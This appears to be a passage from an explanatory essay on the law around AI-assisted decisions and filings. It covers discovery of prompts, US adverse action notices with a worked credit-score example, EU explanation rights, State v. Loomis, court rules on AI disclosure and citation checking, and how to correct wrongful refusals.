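Several civil courts have protected AI-assisted work since then. The work-product rule in federal civil cases covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer, which helps people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a self-represented plaintiff hadn't given up this protection by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court blocked a subpoena asking an AI company for everything a self-represented defendant had typed while preparing his case, according to Spencer Fane.

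These rulings conflict less than they seem to, since they involve different rules and different users. They also give a bank little reassurance. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) warns that most of the protective decisions involved people representing themselves or a state rule that expressly protects a party's own material, and that these decisions don't free a company's employees to discuss legal problems with a consumer chatbot.

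Courts have been more protective of lawyers' own prompts. In two copyright cases, against OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, federal judges in California treated them as work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. But the protection didn't extend to prompts and outputs that the parties had relied on in their filings. In those cases the output was evidence, so it is unclear whether the exception would apply to a brief that a lawyer drafted with a model.

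A record of how a lawyer checked citations is probably easier to obtain than the lawyer's prompts, because the court in *Whiting* ruled that courts may ask lawyers how they checked a brief. Lawyers would do well to keep that record separate from the prompts they used to develop their arguments, so that they can give a judge the record without the prompts.

Expert witnesses have the least protection against disclosure. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case about a Connecticut fuel terminal, the foundation's expert was the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents, and she testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the team's prompts. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that the other side is entitled to examine an expert's methods, and choosing the documents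 was part of hers. The reasoning did not involve privilege.

District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and added that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and that an expert's report must disclose that basis anyway. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. The foundation had told the other side in 2025 that it hadn't stored the experimental ones. The judge gave it until 18 December 2026 to comply.

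A bank that logs less to reduce its legal risk can weaken its own defence. Regulation B already requires it to keep the information it based the refusal on and the reasons it gave. Once it can expect a lawsuit, it must also preserve the relevant prompts and outputs it has, and a court can penalise it for losing them. If it chose not to record which pages the officer opened, the applicant could still use the refusal against it, but the bank would lack its best evidence in the cases where the officer did check the phone bill.

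## Explaining the decision to the person affected

A bank can keep a complete record of a refusal without the applicant knowing the reasons for it. US credit law therefore requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to give the applicant an adverse action notice stating why. EU law gives applicants a different kind of explanation. A criminal defendant whose judge has seen a risk score may learn less about the score than borrowers under either system learn about their credit decisions.

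### What a US lender must tell a refused borrower

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant has a right to specific reasons. Regulation B gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of the decision. The lender can include the reasons in that notice or tell her she has 60 days to ask for them. "You scored 590 and we require 620" isn't enough, because the regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, treats failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient reason.

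The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant. If the lender denied her the loan because of her car's age, the letter must include that reason. The letter doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

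When a score and an officer both play a part, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the bank refuses everyone below 620 on the score alone, the letter lists scored factors. If a score of 590 falls in a gray band where an officer decides, and she refuses, the letter must draw on both the score and what she reviewed. An employee who guesses afterwards why the model produced its result, as allegedly happened at Earnest, can't reliably meet this standard.

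The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to separately disclose any credit score they used, with the key factors that lowered it. The CFPB warns that this list doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. The factors behind a credit bureau's score may differ from those behind the lender's refusal.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender had to give its reasons even if its algorithm was too complex for it to identify them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick reasons on the CFPB's sample form if those weren't the real ones.

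The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both documents as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the CFPB shouldn't enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The Act and Regulation B still bind lenders, and the commentary is still the official interpretation. Together they contain most of what the circulars said. They make no exception for complex models, and the instructions for the sample forms warn lenders against ticking the nearest reason when it isn't the true one.

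The withdrawal matters more for how specific a lender's reasons must be. The 2023 circular suggested that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit because of where she shopped. That is hard to reconcile with commentary that accepts "length of residence". Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) objected that the circular departed from existing law and that the public had no chance to comment on it. Consumers' lawyers may still borrow the circular's arguments, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how to use the withdrawn documents in litigation. But courts have less reason to defer to the circular now that the CFPB has withdrawn it.

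Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version removes the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be discriminatory because it harmed one group more than others. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the duty to give reasons.

### Writing the notice for a score of 590

Suppose the phone bill isn't on the applicant's file this time, and her own debts are the main problem. She earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,400 of it towards debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 48 percent. The bank's model adds up points for five factors.

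The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The bank can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which she fell furthest below the average are the principal reasons.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
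| Debt-to-income ratio of 48% | 70 | 102 | 32 | 115 | 45 |
| Three missed payments | 110 | 128 | 18 | 146 | 36 |
| Card balances near their limits | 95 | 107 | 12 | 120 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 137 | None | 170 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 165 | 150 | None | 168 | 3 |
| **Total** | **590** | **624** | | **719** | |

The debt-to-income ratio costs her the most points either way. But the length of her credit history is a fourth reason by the second method, while by the first it counted in her favour. Using the first method, the bank could write:

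> We cannot approve your application for a personal loan. The principal reasons are that your monthly debt payments are too high for your income, you missed payments on credit accounts, and your card balances are too high for your credit limits.

The full letter would also contain the standard notice about discrimination, the name of the agency that supervises the bank, and the disclosures about her credit report.

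A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have led to a different result. If lowering the ratio from 48 to 36 percent adds 35 points, the bank could write:

> If your monthly debt payments had been 36 percent of your income instead of 48 percent, and everything else had stayed the same, you would have scored 625 and our software would have recommended approval.

The notice lists what counted against the applicant, while the counterfactual shows what would have been enough for approval, which was cutting her payments to $1,800 a month or earning about $6,667. A factor can appear in one but not the other. If a clean payment record would have added 25 points, she would still have been refused at 615, but the bank must disclose the missed payments because they are a principal reason for the refusal. Ten more years in the same job might have added 30 points and brought her to 620,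 but her time in the job isn't a reason for the refusal.

Regulation B requires the notice but not the counterfactual, and a lender can't send the counterfactual instead. The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who plans to reapply, provided the bank picks a change she can make. It is also easier to mistake for a promise of approval, even though the bank may have raised its cut-off or replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

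### When factors move together

People with high card balances usually have high debt payments too, so a model can predict about equally well by putting most of the weight on either factor. Suppose the bank retrains its model on another year of loans. The applicant still scores 590, and her risk hasn't changed, but the points have moved:

| | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from debt-to-income ratio | 32 | 14 |
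| Shortfall from card balances | 12 | 30 |
| First reason in the notice | Debt-to-income ratio | Card balances |
| Score if she earns more and the ratio falls to 36% | 625 | 605 |
| Score if she pays down her cards, which improves both | 638 | 638 |

Each notice would be accurate for the model that produced it. But if she takes a second job because of the first letter and applies again after the retraining, the bank refuses her at 605. If she pays down her cards instead, she passes under either model. A bank that wants its advice to last should therefore describe an action, such as paying off card debt, and check that it works across several versions of the model. It can't choose the legally required reasons this way, because those have to match the model it used.

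Machine-learning models often have no points table, so the bank needs a separate method to divide the shortfall among the factors. Different methods can divide it differently between two factors that move together, which can change the order of the reasons even when the model stays the same. A bank should choose its method in advance and record the choice. Otherwise, it could pick whichever method gives the reasons that embarrass it least.

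### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and Article 86

In the EU, an applicant refused by software can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her too risky. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, how it had reached the result.

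The court held that the person affected was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, might suffice.

The company couldn't refuse simply by invoking trade secrets, as SCHUFA had done when it withheld its weights. It must give any information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected national rules that always exclude trade secrets from the right of access. In practice, the conflict may be smaller than scoring companies fear, since an applicant can use an explanation such as "36 percent instead of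 48" without seeing the formula.

The bank's US notice might not satisfy the European court, because it doesn't have to include how a factor affected the result. The single counterfactual comes closer, but it doesn't show that the missed payments mattered. A lender that operates in both the US and Europe would be safest giving both statements.

This right applies only to automated decisions, so it may not apply if an officer really decides. Article 86 of the AI Act covers that case for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. If a decision based on the system's output significantly affects a person, and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to explain how the score of 590 affected the decision and what the officer added. Article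 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, which has a general start date of August 2026. However, the right to an explanation depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and that classification belongs to the postponed chapter. A lender could avoid a dispute over the date by answering requests for explanations now.

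### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee a police officer. A report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. The company that made COMPAS wouldn't disclose how the tool weighted the answers used to calculate the scores.

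In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation used in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it anyway. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

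The Wisconsin court did limit how judges use the scores. They can't use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The report must also warn the judge that:

- the formula is a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores describe groups of offenders, and can't identify a particular person as high-risk;
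- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too highly;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

These warnings apply equally to every defendant, so Loomis couldn't learn from them which of his answers had raised his scores. He could correct a wrong answer, but he wouldn't know whether it had affected them. The woman who was refused a personal loan gets more specific reasons than he did.

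The court's argument that the judge had other reasons for the sentence is also awkward. If the scores had no effect on the sentence, it is hard to see what they were for, and if they had an effect, Loomis needed a way to contest it. The best defence of the decision is that a defendant can't inspect a human judge's intuition either, though a judge has to give reasons in open court and a higher court can review them. A company could provide something similar by showing how each score would change if an answer were different, without publishing its formula.

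### Disclosing AI use in filings

Whether a lawyer must tell the court that AI drafted a brief depends on where the lawyer files it. In Colorado's federal trial court, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who contributed to a filing to sign a statement about whether they used generative AI. If they did, they must certify that a person checked the AI's language, even if somebody later edited it, and that the citations are real. Another judge in the same court may have no such order. In the Eastern District of Virginia, the Alexandria judges don't plan to issue any, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026).

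Newer rules tend to require checking instead of disclosure. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that anyone who signs a filing certifies that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of Florida Creates Statewide Standard For Artificial Intelligence Certification* reports that the court also overrode local orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use.

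The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit covers Colorado and five other states. From 1 January 2027, under its Rule 46.5, a signature on a filing will certify that a human has independently verified that each authority exists, is quoted accurately and supports the point it is cited for. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) reports that the September draft of the rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI. After public comments, the court extended it to every filing. A lawyer who breaks the rule risks losing the argument concerned, and the court can also sanction the client.

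Other courts see no need for a new rule. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certificate but dropped it in 2024. In her *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), Magistrate Judge Patricia Barksdale of Florida asked the federal rules committee to add Florida's wording to Rule 11, hoping to prevent more orders from individual judges. But *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the committee's papers for its October 2026 meeting recommended against an AI-specific certificate, on the ground that Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need.

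### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but no current rule squarely prevents a party from getting around it by presenting software output through a witness who isn't an expert. That witness could be a technician who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the program works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

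Proposed Rule 707, which isn't in force, would apply the standards for experts to machine-generated evidence. The rules committee published a draft in August 2025, and critics objected that "machine-generated" evidence could include ordinary location data and surveillance footage, according to The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026, the committee declined to send the rule forward and rewrote it.

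Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, sets out the new version in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). It would cover only artificial intelligence, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain a system's result, the judge should usually exclude it, though an expert could still get it admitted with validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee would have to publish this version for comment again before it could go forward.

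Speakers at expert panels in October struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software. By November, Overley (2026) was reporting in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the rulemaking project.

Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Loomis even if it had existed. Wisconsin has its own evidence rules, and the federal ones mostly don't apply to sentencing or bail hearings, where judges use risk scores. The rule could matter if the loan applicant sued and the bank offered its model's output to prove she was likely to default. The bank would then have to show the model was reliable and couldn't just have a loan officer read out the number.

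### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory disclosure can argue that a judge who knows that a lawyer used AI can check the citations before relying on them, and that a lawyer who has to sign a statement about AI may remember to check the cited cases. But a certificate that somebody checked the brief gives the lawyer the same reminder without disclosing AI use. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) favours such certificates but concedes that their effect is unproven.

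Opponents, including Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, point out that courts have already punished fabricated citations under existing rules. A careless lawyer may also sign the statement without reading it, and a dishonest one will lie. If nearly every lawyer uses some AI, nearly every filing will carry the label, and judges will stop noticing it.

People make citation errors too. The Fifth Circuit's notice rejecting its AI rule cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on attorney discipline. The National Law Review found no evidence that AI caused the mistake, which the court has since corrected. A disclosure rule would not have caught the error, but reading the cited rule would have.

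The opponents seem to have the better case on briefs. A judge can look up a citation without knowing who or what wrote it, so requiring citation checks makes more sense than requiring labels for AI use.

That reasoning doesn't extend to a risk score or an expert's analysis, because the reader can't verify the result without knowing how it was produced. Loomis couldn't have challenged a score he hadn't heard of, and an opponent can't question an expert's choice of documents if she doesn't know that software made it. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge in England has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. Compulsory disclosure is easiest to justify in cases like these.

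### Contesting a refusal and reopening similar ones

An explanation is most valuable when the decision was wrong. Suppose now that the stranger's phone bill is on the applicant's credit file and the notice gives "unpaid account" as a principal reason. In the United States, she could contest the refusal in this order:

1. **Get the file.** The notice names the credit bureau, and she can have a free copy of her report if she asks within 60 days. "Unpaid account" alone wouldn't tell her that the account belongs to somebody else.
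2. **Dispute the entry.** The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. She can also send the phone company proof of her address.
3. **Ask the bank to decide again.** She should send the evidence without waiting for the bureau, particularly if she could lose a house in the meantime. US law gives her no general right to a second decision, whereas an EU or UK applicant refused by software alone can usually demand that a person reconsider.
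4. **Take it outside the bank.** If the bank won't correct the mistake, she can complain to its regulator or sue.

The bank should assign the second decision to an officer who didn't make the first and who can order a new score. If the officer refuses again, the applicant needs new reasons, since the old ones may no longer be true.

The bank also has to ask why the bill was in her file. If its software matches accounts to people by name alone, other applicants have the same problem, and most won't complain. The audit trail should let the bank find every application processed since the fault began. Suppose it finds 12,000 refusals, 240 of which involved an account matched only by name, and staff establish that 90 of those accounts belonged to someone else. When the bank rescores the 90 applicants using the data as it stood at the time, 55 reach 620.

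The bank should write to those 55 and offer a fresh decision without making them reapply. The other 35 still do not qualify, but their letters may have given a false reason, so they need corrected ones. A search of refusals would miss customers who got loans at a higher interest rate because of the same fault. The bank should look for them too and refund the difference.

Omissions, such as a hospital letter missing from a summary, are harder to trace because no field in the log records them. The bank could start by checking the summaries of applicants just below the cut-off.

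A lawyer who discovers a fabricated citation should withdraw it, tell the judge and the other side, and then check earlier filings he prepared the same way. Courts have a harder time correcting their own mistakes. A debtor can ask a judge to set aside a default judgment, but someone who never responded to the lawsuit may not know about the judgment until money is taken from her wages. If the Los Angeles court found that its staff had been missing expired claims, it would have to search its records and contact the debtors itself.
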